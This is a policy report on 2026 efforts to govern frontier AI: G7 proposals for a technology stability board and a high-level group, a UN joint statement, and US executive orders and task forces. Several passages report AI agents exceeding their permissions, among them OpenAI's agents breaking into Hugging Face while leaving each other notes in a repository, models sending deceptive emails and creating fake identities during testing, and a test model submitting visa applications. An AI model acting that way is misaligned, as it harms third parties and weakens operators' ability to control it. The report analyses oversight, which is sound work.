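He had already compared AI with finance twice in June. Speaking to reporters in Ireland after the US order against Anthropic, he likened dependence on a few powerful models to the links between banks in 2008, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Three days later, at the Évian lunch, he compared Altman's proposed forum with the Financial Stability Board.

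These comparisons were about different dangers. In Ireland, Carney worried that customers could suddenly lose a model they relied on. By September, the main public worry was that a model might itself cause harm. Assessing models before release could reduce that harm, but it wouldn't have stopped Washington from forcing Fable 5 offline.

The Financial Stability Board began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bankers set up in 1999. The G20 leaders enlarged and renamed it after the 2008 crisis. Its members now include finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China. International financial institutions and the bodies that write standards for banking, insurance and securities also belong. The board consults about 70 more jurisdictions through six regional groups, and the Bank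 for International Settlements hosts its secretariat in Basel (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

The board's members look for weaknesses in the financial system, agree on recommendations and review whether each country has carried them out. The recommendations have no legal force, so each government has to put them into its own laws or supervisory rules. For example, the board publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national supervisors then make those banks hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. A country that ignores a recommendation pays no fine, but the board's published reviews can embarrass it, and investors may see its banks as riskier.

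The board used the same method on frontier AI in 2026. In April it was collecting information from its members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model to share with regulators and central banks elsewhere. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem, who heads the board's main risk-monitoring committee, said officials had "work to do" to judge how serious the danger was compared with others, according to Claims Journal (2026).

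By June the members of the Financial Stability Board were discussing frontier AI models and the conflict in the Middle East as sources of instability. The board warned in a statement that such models might sharply increase cyber risks, and that banks could add to them by rushing to patch their software (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The members also welcomed a report on how financial institutions should adopt AI, which the board then opened to public comment. In August the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He asked governments to support the "safe and responsible" release of models as a priority.

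The United States, which held the G20 presidency, had requested the report on adopting AI. The Trump administration was evidently willing to have an international body without legal powers write guidance on AI. But the guidance was for banks that use AI, not the companies that build it, so the request is only weak evidence that Washington might accept a similar board for frontier models.

### How well the comparison holds

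Solomon proposed a more active role for the board than the Financial Stability Board has. He said it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). L'Écho de Laval reported in French that the purpose would be to make sure the models were "conformes" to their function (roughly, fit for purpose).

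The Financial Stability Board helps national supervisors work to similar standards but leaves bank inspections to them. It doesn't approve financial products before banks sell them. An international body that assessed each new model would be more like a medicines regulator. Carney may have had something looser in mind, since he spoke only of a body along the same lines as the board, but the two men's descriptions aren't obviously compatible.

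Fitness for purpose is also an awkward standard for a frontier model, which has no single purpose. A model that can break into a company's network may be doing what a security tester wants, but it could do the same for a criminal. A useful assessment would have to cover what a model can do if misused and whether it stays under its operators' control, as well as whether it does its intended job.

Several features of financial supervision carry over to AI. Banks and AI models can both cause damage across borders, so one country's careful rules won't fully protect it from another's lax ones. Both industries also depend on a few very large companies. Bailey warned that AI-driven cyberattacks could undermine confidence across the markets, especially because financial firms rely on a few outside technology providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm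 Over Frontier AI Risks*. A body that only makes recommendations also doesn't need a treaty, which would take years to negotiate and would probably fail in the US Senate.

The comparison is weakest on who would carry out the recommendations. The Financial Stability Board coordinates supervisors who can already demand a bank's records and restrict its business. Most countries have no equivalent for AI. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey's August letter said many countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models. The EU is the main exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself. Elsewhere, AI security institutes rely largely on companies voluntarily giving them access. A technology stability board would therefore need its members to create national supervisors first, or it would need powers of its own, which the Financial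 Stability Board doesn't have.

Oversight of AI would also be much less reciprocal than oversight of banks. The banks on the Financial Stability Board's list come from North America, Europe and Asia, so each of the main governments accepts scrutiny of its own banks in return for scrutiny of foreign ones. Most frontier AI models come from a few American companies. If the United States joined a board that assessed them, it would open its industry to foreign examination and get relatively little in return, at least while China stayed outside. The Financial Stability Board includes China, but the forum that the executives discussed at Évian was meant for democracies.

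Measurement is also harder for AI, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. Supervisors have agreed on how to calculate a bank's capital as a share of its risks, while AI institutes can't yet count on getting comparable scores for the same model. But banks have also reached quite different estimates of the risk of the same loans, and supervisors spent years narrowing the gap. The institutes have begun a similar process by working on common testing methods.

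But they have less time to do it. Central bankers and supervisors agreed on the Basel III capital rules in 2010, and banks had until 2019 to meet the main ones in full. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release. A board that met a few times a year could agree on which dangers to test for and what counts as a serious result, but it would need permanent technical staff and early access to assess each model.

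Copying the Financial Stability Board also wouldn't avoid an American veto, because that board decides by consensus, just as the G7 does. Its members usually agree because they remember what bank failures cost them in 2008 and already accept that governments should supervise banks. In September 2026 the G7 governments had no such shared view about AI.

The Financial Stability Board could take on part of the job. It was already looking at what it could do about frontier AI, but only within its mandate, which covers threats to the financial system. It has no particular reason to examine whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, had argued that AI's problems were too varied, and geopolitics too complicated, for any one global body, and noted that many people expected several overlapping institutions instead. A modest technology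 stability board that connected the existing institutes would fit that expectation better than one that tried to assess every model itself.

### The G7 talks of 22 September

Solomon said on Tuesday 22 September that he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about establishing a technology stability board. He had discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the Friday before. The Canadian reports don't name any other minister who took part in the G7 talks or describe how anyone responded to the idea. L'Écho de Laval noted that nobody had yet announced or set up such an institution.

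These talks were probably the ministers' meeting that September at which Le Hénanff sought her counterparts' support for the high-level group. France held the presidency, so it would normally have convened the ministers, and Macron had announced a September meeting on much the same subject. But the Canadian reports mention neither Le Hénanff nor a French plan, so this inference is based on timing. Solomon may have told Canadian journalists about the Canadian idea and left out the French one, or he may have been describing separate conversations.

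The French and Canadian proposals would have placed quite different demands on the United States. France wanted a group of senior officials from the seven governments to coordinate work that was scattered across the G7 tracks. Such a group needs little more than members and regular meetings, and a government can take part without showing anyone an unreleased model. Canada wanted an international institution to assess models. It would need money, technical staff and secure computers, and most importantly, American companies would have to give it their most valuable products before launch.

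The intended membership also differed. The French group would belong to the G7, whereas Carney spoke of a global body and Solomon was also approaching G20 countries. A wider membership would give the board's standards more reach but make the US government and the companies more nervous about who could see the models.

But the two ideas were compatible. An institution that found a dangerous ability in a new model would need to report it to someone, and a group of senior officials from the main governments would be a sensible choice. Without such an institution, the officials would have to rely on what companies and national institutes chose to share. France could reasonably have seen its group as a first step towards Canada's board, and Carney's word "ultimately" suggests that he saw the board as a long-term aim. France put its idea in writing in the chair's statement of 20 October.

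Canada didn't present itself as the leader of the effort. When journalists asked on 16 September whether it would take charge of creating the board, Solomon said these weren't conversations "that one country is trying to take credit for". On 23 September he said Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for "regulation on AI safety and reliability", but again suggested that it wasn't leading, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Not claiming leadership makes it easier for others to join, but it also meant that no government was clearly responsible for writing down the board's powers, membership or budget.

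Solomon's use of the word "regulation" probably did not help win US support. French officials had said in May that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating the industry. A board that compared test results might have stayed within that limit, but one that regulated AI clearly would not have.

### The same day at the United Nations

World leaders were in New York that week for the UN General Assembly. On 22 September, the day of the G7 talks, 20 countries issued a joint statement there calling for stronger oversight of AI. Carney signed it for Canada. The other signatories included Germany, Finland, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey.

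They warned that frontier AI models were advancing quickly and posed "serious risks to safety and security" if not properly managed. They based this partly on recent incidents in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents were a stronger basis for the warning than predictions of extinction, because governments can investigate an intrusion and agree on what happened.

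The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification (checks that companies or governments were doing what they had promised) and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a response, such as being able to break into well-defended networks without human help. The plan included elements of both G7 ideas, since it combined technical standards, which Canada's board would need, with meetings of governments, which France wanted to organise.

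It was also the least definite of the three, because a promise to explore an institution doesn't commit anyone to creating one. The 20 countries were only about a tenth of the UN's membership. Still, the statement let governments take a public position without American consent, which they couldn't do in a G7 joint declaration. Canada and Germany had now endorsed the idea of an international institution that would set standards for AI, so they could easily accept a French proposal for a group of officials.

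Trump spoke to the General Assembly the same day and said that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence". The phrase fits an institution that would verify whether American companies followed international standards much better than it fits meetings where officials from seven governments compare what they know about frontier models. The United States was already taking part in similar exchanges through the network of AI security institutes.

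But Trump didn't draw that distinction. He had just rejected global control of AI, so American officials had little reason to defend a new international group on the subject, even one with modest powers. He was also about to set up a national body, the Super Intelligence Force.

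## October 2026: the Super Intelligence Force and US model reviews

By October 2026, the White House had two main arrangements for frontier AI models, which it later cited when it turned down France's plan. Companies could voluntarily submit new models for government review before release, under a framework that officials presented in August but didn't publish. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, would coordinate federal policy. Congress had passed no law to create either.

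### The executive order of 2 June

The framework came from an executive order that President Trump signed without a ceremony on 2 June. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else. The revised order cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called the AI industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

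The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how a review should work. Officials first develop classified tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while still working on the model.

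The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that limit applies only to the period before the release to partners.

The order put the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) in charge of designing the framework. It also directed them to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The Treasury's leading role fits the worry about banks that the G7 leaders expressed at Évian two weeks later.

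The tests cover only cyber abilities. Four days before Trump signed the order, the United States had joined the other G7 countries in a digital ministers' declaration that also named chemical, biological and radiological weapons as risks of AI. The order doesn't require tests for any of these, or for loss of control.

The June order also bars officials from using it to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Yet ten days later, the Commerce Department's export order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The two orders don't conflict legally, because export controls are a separate power that the June order didn't change. But a company deciding whether to volunteer for a review now knew that the government could act against a model after the review.

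Google's head of public affairs, Kent Walker, called the June order an "important step forward", and Anthropic also welcomed it, according to Aletihad (2026). Their support is weak evidence that the reviews would work, since the order required little of them. President Biden's order on AI, which Trump scrapped on his first day back in office, had required companies to share safety test results with the government. The EU's AI Act goes further, with binding duties to test the most powerful models and report incidents.

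### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration didn't plan to publish it, Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Most of what is known about its contents comes from press reports and unnamed people familiar with the talks.

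By these accounts, the framework covers closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies review the models. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch-ready as possible.

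A nearly finished model is the right one to test for finding out what customers will be able to do with it, but testing that late leaves little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch. Thirty days is still much longer than the four days the UK's AI Security Institute had with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The timing leaves a larger gap, because a model can cause harm before anyone plans to release it. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when AI agents were evaluating an unreleased model. The agents struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Eventually they used it like a message board to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A review in the last month before launch would have come too late to stop this.

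The framework may narrow the gap slightly. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees would reportedly have limited access. This would restrict the company's internal use of a new model for a few weeks, but not during the months of development before the review.

The secure environment also makes sense for safety, because a government that tests dangerous abilities can cause an AI incident itself if it doesn't contain the model. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards for the test.

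Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies probably would not have volunteered for an American review anyway. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight developers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Some of these developers also worry about losing customers to closed models that look "government-approved".

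Nolan reports no official reason for keeping the text private. Part of the reason may be that the June order classified the benchmarking process. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, as Canada's AI institute has argued, but less so for the general rules, such as which agencies take part, what a company promises and what happens if a model does badly.

The Washington non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" that could turn out more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the text. The order against Anthropic gives Thierer's concern some support, because it showed that a company can lose permission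 to sell a model at very short notice. But no published rule makes a company wait for the government's approval, so "licensing" overstates what is known.

The secrecy also affected the other G7 governments. In May their digital ministers had promised to work on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, but they can't compare an American threshold they haven't seen. The NSA might share it privately with Britain and Canada, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but France, Germany, Italy and Japan aren't members.

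The allies also didn't know whether the "trusted partners" could include foreign organisations. The phrase was in the June order before the leaders discussed a trusted partners scheme at Évian. The order doesn't exclude foreigners, but its examples of who should get help with cyber defence are all domestic, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The administration kept the list of partners private along with the rest of the framework.

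### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The US government already had a body for testing models, CAISI. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before release, and CAISI was to lead the evaluations, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. It was to test the models' capabilities and security, a broader scope than the cyber tests in the June order.

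The June order gave CAISI a much smaller role and doesn't name it. The three departments in charge only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order doesn't list Commerce among the officials the NSA director should consult before deciding whether a model is covered.

CAISI may have continued testing. Its agreements with companies were separate from the order, and its researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards during the dispute in June. It could also be supplying staff or methods for the new reviews, since the order lets the lead departments work with other agencies. Its role in the August framework is unclear from the public documents.

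CAISI represents the United States in the international network of AI security institutes, so its role matters for cooperation with the G7. If the most important American tests move to the NSA, CAISI can still attend the network's meetings but may have less to tell its partners. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected to the move for domestic reasons, arguing that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

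### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after rejecting global control of AI at the United Nations, Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

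OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026, Axios), the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign, and neither did Amazon.

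Six of the largest AI companies agreed in the accord to police themselves. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vice President Vance promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). He had made a similar case at the 2025 Paris summit, where he also warned that dominant companies may ask for safety rules that suit themselves.

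The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text supports Amodei's reading because its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for stricter rules.

The requirement for outside evaluators is the most useful part, because it would let someone other than the developer check a model. Its value depends on who picks the evaluators, what access they get and whether they can publish bad results, and a single page leaves little space for such details. Better internal controls don't help much if executives can ignore what the controls reveal. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models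 began hacking outside systems.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

Later the same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government. The order applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law. His science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

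AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Under the order, the term also covers software that sorts an agency's mail. This broader meaning could cause problems in a law or an international text, where a definition determines which systems a rule covers. A government that wanted special precautions for systems beyond human ability would need a different term for them.

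In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reported for Newsweek that some agencies still wrote "AI" in early December, even though Trump had called people who didn't use the new term "the enemy". On 4 December, Trump said the technology was "not artificial, it's super". He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

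### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on Sunday 4 October. According to his post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), its task was to coordinate the federal government's efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He added that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. He put leadership in the technology first and didn't mention safety in that description of the task.

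Four officials lead the force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is a vice chair
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring

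Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

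The four leaders are senior and have direct access to the president, which should help them settle disputes between departments. Such disputes were likely because the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the NSA all had some part in AI policy by then. But like the June order, the choice of leaders favours national security. Two of the four come from intelligence and defence, and none comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian testers and manages its export controls.

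The force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The members also decided to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". This range of risks is broader than the one in the June order and comes close to the list that concerned the G7.

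Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the September accord. If the group checks whether companies keep their promises, the accord will have some official follow-up, which it lacked when the companies signed it. The meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

### What the force can do

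The force's announced tasks don't include testing models, which remains the job of CAISI and the agencies in the August framework. The force could ask them for results, and its leaders are senior enough to expect an answer, but neither Trump's announcement nor the reported decisions of the first meeting give it its own testers.

The force does plan to receive reports of AI incidents, and Michael is responsible for building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The force already had a case to handle, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. In the week of the first meeting, its leaders warned companies that reporting problems late, fixing them poorly or refusing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

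A reporting system could be the force's most useful contribution. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic had promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly. A common system could extend that promise to other companies and show officials whether several had the same problem. It would work only if companies knew what counted as an incident and how soon they had to report it. The October accounts don't cover either point, or whether the government would pass a warning on to other countries.

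They also don't explain what "will not be tolerated" would mean. Neither the announcement nor the reports of the first meeting mention any power to fine a company, demand its documents or stop a release. A president can't give a task force new regulatory powers without a basis in law, so its strength depends on the powers its members' agencies already have.

Companies have good reasons to cooperate with the force even though it can't order them to. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it has used this power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. It could in principle do the same to an AI company that publicly promised outside audits but didn't carry them out, though it would have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead people. The Pentagon can choose which AI companies to buy from. The Commerce Department, which is outside the force's leadership,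 can use export controls, as it did in June.

The force's dealings with other governments are the least clear part of its role. The groups that Trump told it to consult include churches and power companies but no foreign governments. Individual members deal with allies in their own jobs, as Bessent does with the other G7 finance ministers, so the force could discuss AI incidents with them. But Trump's announcement didn't give it this task, and allies had no obvious contact for reporting a dangerous model.

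In early December the force was less than halfway through its 120 days, which end around 12 February 2027. It is unclear how much progress it had made on the reporting system or the risk report. The deadline falls about six weeks after the United States takes over the G7 presidency from France, so the other members would not learn what the force had decided until the US was setting the agenda.

### Bills in Congress

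Members of Congress had proposed stronger powers, but none had become law by early December. Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI models under civilian control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares it with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

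## 20 October 2026: what the French proposal said

France put its idea for a high-level group in writing on 20 October 2026, in the chair's statement after an online meeting of the G7's digital ministers. The passage on the group describes it as one of several ways the G7 might coordinate its work on frontier AI models and gives it no role in testing them.

### The meeting and its text

Anne Le Hénanff hosted the meeting. The seven governments, the European Union and the OECD discussed AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the other subject, protecting young people online. Kenya and South Korea belong to the network of AI security institutes and could have contributed to the AI discussion, but France kept it within the G7 and the OECD.

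France also proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online. Japan's communications ministry expected talks on launching it, according to 春夏冬, so the platform had a clearer next step after the meeting than the high-level group did.

The ministry announced the results on 21 October and provided a provisional Japanese translation of the chair's statement. English quotations from that version have been translated twice, so they may differ slightly from France's original wording.

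The October meeting's use of a chair's statement doesn't show whether anyone had already refused a common text. The two Canadian officials who led the G7's Cybersecurity Working Group used the same form in 2025 to report on routine work, such as training and building security into software from the start (Khoury and MacSween, *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting*, 2025). But the digital ministers had agreed on joint declarations in Paris in May and in Montreal the previous December (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). The October meeting was an online follow-up, which might explain the lighter format.

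### The risks and what developers could do

The statement describes AI's "transformative opportunities" for productivity, public services, science and medicine, then divides the risks into two kinds. The first comes from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second comes from malicious people using models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

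Loss of control was new, since the ministers hadn't mentioned it in their May declaration. Incidents over the summer meant they no longer had to rely on predictions to discuss it. Britain's AI minister told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute among those that had reported such cases. In each case, the agent had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement.

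In the statement, France also gave its presidency's view that frontier AI models cross borders in their development, deployment and effects, so their opportunities and risks are "inherently global". It attributed other points to the ministers or to the discussion as a whole. The difference may just be stylistic, or it may mean that another member was unwilling to endorse the idea, four weeks after President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI.

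The ministers then discussed what providers of frontier AI models could do to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of development. France specified that this included the period before a model goes into use or onto the market. An obvious example is pre-deployment testing, which the leaders hadn't mentioned in their paragraph on frontier models at Évian.

But the ministers discussed only what providers *could* do, and didn't agree on anything that providers should or must do. France also recorded that the members' approaches were converging. This is true of testing itself, because the American, British and European authorities all want the strongest models examined before public release. They still disagree about whether to require it, since only the EU makes such tests a legal duty. In November the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the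 "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in the UK's rules (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### Information sharing and existing bodies

In the most practical part of the statement, France recorded a need for G7 members to coordinate how they understand, identify and share information about risks and incidents involving frontier AI models. Sharing reports of incidents should be easier than agreeing on risks, because two governments can exchange the facts of a break-in even if they disagree about what the next model will be able to do or what level of ability should count as dangerous.

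The United States also wanted this kind of information. The Super Intelligence Force was planning an incident reporting system that could have supplied much of what the G7 hoped to share, if the United States had chosen to pass the warnings on.

France said the G7 had a "unique role" as a place where like-minded countries could coordinate on the security of frontier models. The statement recommends using the work of existing national and international bodies, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, and doesn't propose a new testing body. It names the network of AI security institutes, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework and several standards organisations.

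Those organisations are ISO and IEC, which publish technical standards for worldwide use, and the European bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's standards can help companies show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop. Narayan cited a finding by the AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could handle had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that rate continued, the tasks would become more than a hundred times longer in the time it takes to develop a standard. Standards organisations are therefore better suited to lasting questions, such as how to document a test, than to deciding which abilities are currently dangerous.

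The network is the only international body on the list that brings together people who test frontier models themselves, and they usually need the developer's permission. France's plan to use existing bodies would therefore have left the companies in control of access to their models.

### The passage on the high-level group

According to the statement, G7 members "were able to consider" several potential ways to strengthen coordination, based on existing G7 channels. One was "the option of establishing a dedicated high-level group" to ease coordination between the relevant G7 tracks, including when "serious and rapidly evolving" developments involving frontier models cut across several fields.

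The proposal is worded very cautiously. Members can consider an option without supporting it, and the text doesn't record support from any government besides France. It also sets no date for a decision. As 春夏冬 points out, the ministers had not decided to create the group.

In the part about emergencies, the Japanese version uses the word *kaihatsu*, which normally refers to developing a product, but the sentence is about cases where such developments "occur". The original probably had "developments" in the sense of events. If so, the group would wait for something to go wrong before responding, whereas following the development of new models would require it to know what companies were building.

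Emergencies were only one of the group's possible uses, so France seems to have wanted it for routine coordination too. It could have been a standing committee with regular meetings, or little more than a list of senior people to call in a crisis. The White House later complained about bureaucracy, which fits a committee better.

### The four channels it would connect

A footnote to the statement lists the existing channels but describes the membership of only two, the Cybersecurity Working Group and the Cyber Expert Group. The other two entries in the table below are based on which ministries run those tracks.

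| Channel | Who takes part | Field or track |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials from digital ministries | Digital |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | Cybersecurity |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors | Finance |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Diplomats | Foreign affairs |

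The Digital and Technology Working Group prepares the digital ministers' work and handles most of the G7's AI policy. Its officials know the companies and the rules, but they don't normally deal with a computer break-in while it is happening. The American side of this track is close to the president. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, represented the United States at the Montreal meeting, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

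The agencies in the Cybersecurity Working Group respond to attacks, and some of them belong to intelligence services. Khoury, for example, worked for the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications for Canada. The agencies therefore have good information, but they can't share all of it with a digital ministry. The two groups aren't completely separate, because the digital ministers' May declaration referred to the cybersecurity group's work on AI (G7, 2026).

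The G7 Cyber Expert Group protects the financial system. In a September 2025 statement on AI, it encouraged governments to monitor the technology, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cyber risks early (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025).

The Ise-Shima Cyber Group is named after the place in Japan where the G7 leaders agreed to create it in 2016. Its diplomats discuss how states should behave in cyberspace and what to do when one state attacks another.

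Three of the four channels deal with computer security, and none specialises in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, although the statement names all three as risks. The G7 has a body for this subject, the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which dates from 2002, but the footnote doesn't list it. If a tester found that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, none of the listed channels would be the obvious one to call. A high-level group could fill this gap, but only if its members also had contacts among weapons and health experts.

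### An illustration: the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates how one incident could involve all four channels. The illustration is hypothetical and does not describe how G7 officials responded. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that developers around the world download.

The victim of such a break-in may not know at first that the intruder is an AI system, and would naturally report the break-in to a national cybersecurity agency. The agency could warn its counterparts in the Cybersecurity Working Group about the method of attack and the flaws to patch. If the attack looked sophisticated, officials might suspect a foreign government, which would interest the diplomats in the Ise-Shima Cyber Group.

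Once OpenAI recognised its own agents as the source, officials would want to know why the agents had done it, whether other companies' models might do the same, and what precautions had failed during testing. Those questions belong to the Digital and Technology Working Group and the AI security institutes. Meanwhile, financial supervisors would need to find out whether banks had downloaded anything the intruder could have altered.

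Seven governments and the EU each have people in four channels, so up to 32 sets of officials might need the same facts. A high-level group would have given each government one senior person to receive the first warning and pass it on at home. The group could have agreed which channel should lead, told the diplomats that no state was responsible, and asked the institutes to look for similar behaviour in other models. It would mainly have saved time, which matters when other companies may be running the same kind of agent.

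The French proposal couldn't have prevented the break-in. Foreign officials could have acted on the notes the agents left for one another only if OpenAI had told them, and the October statement doesn't require companies to report incidents. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap, so even a government with an advanced testing institute couldn't count on a warning.

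The group would also have depended heavily on Washington, because OpenAI is an American company. France might have learned something from the victim, Hugging Face, which has French founders and a large office in Paris, but the explanation for the agents' behaviour was in OpenAI's records. Without the United States, the other members could have organised their own response and asked OpenAI for help, but none of them would have had direct authority over it.

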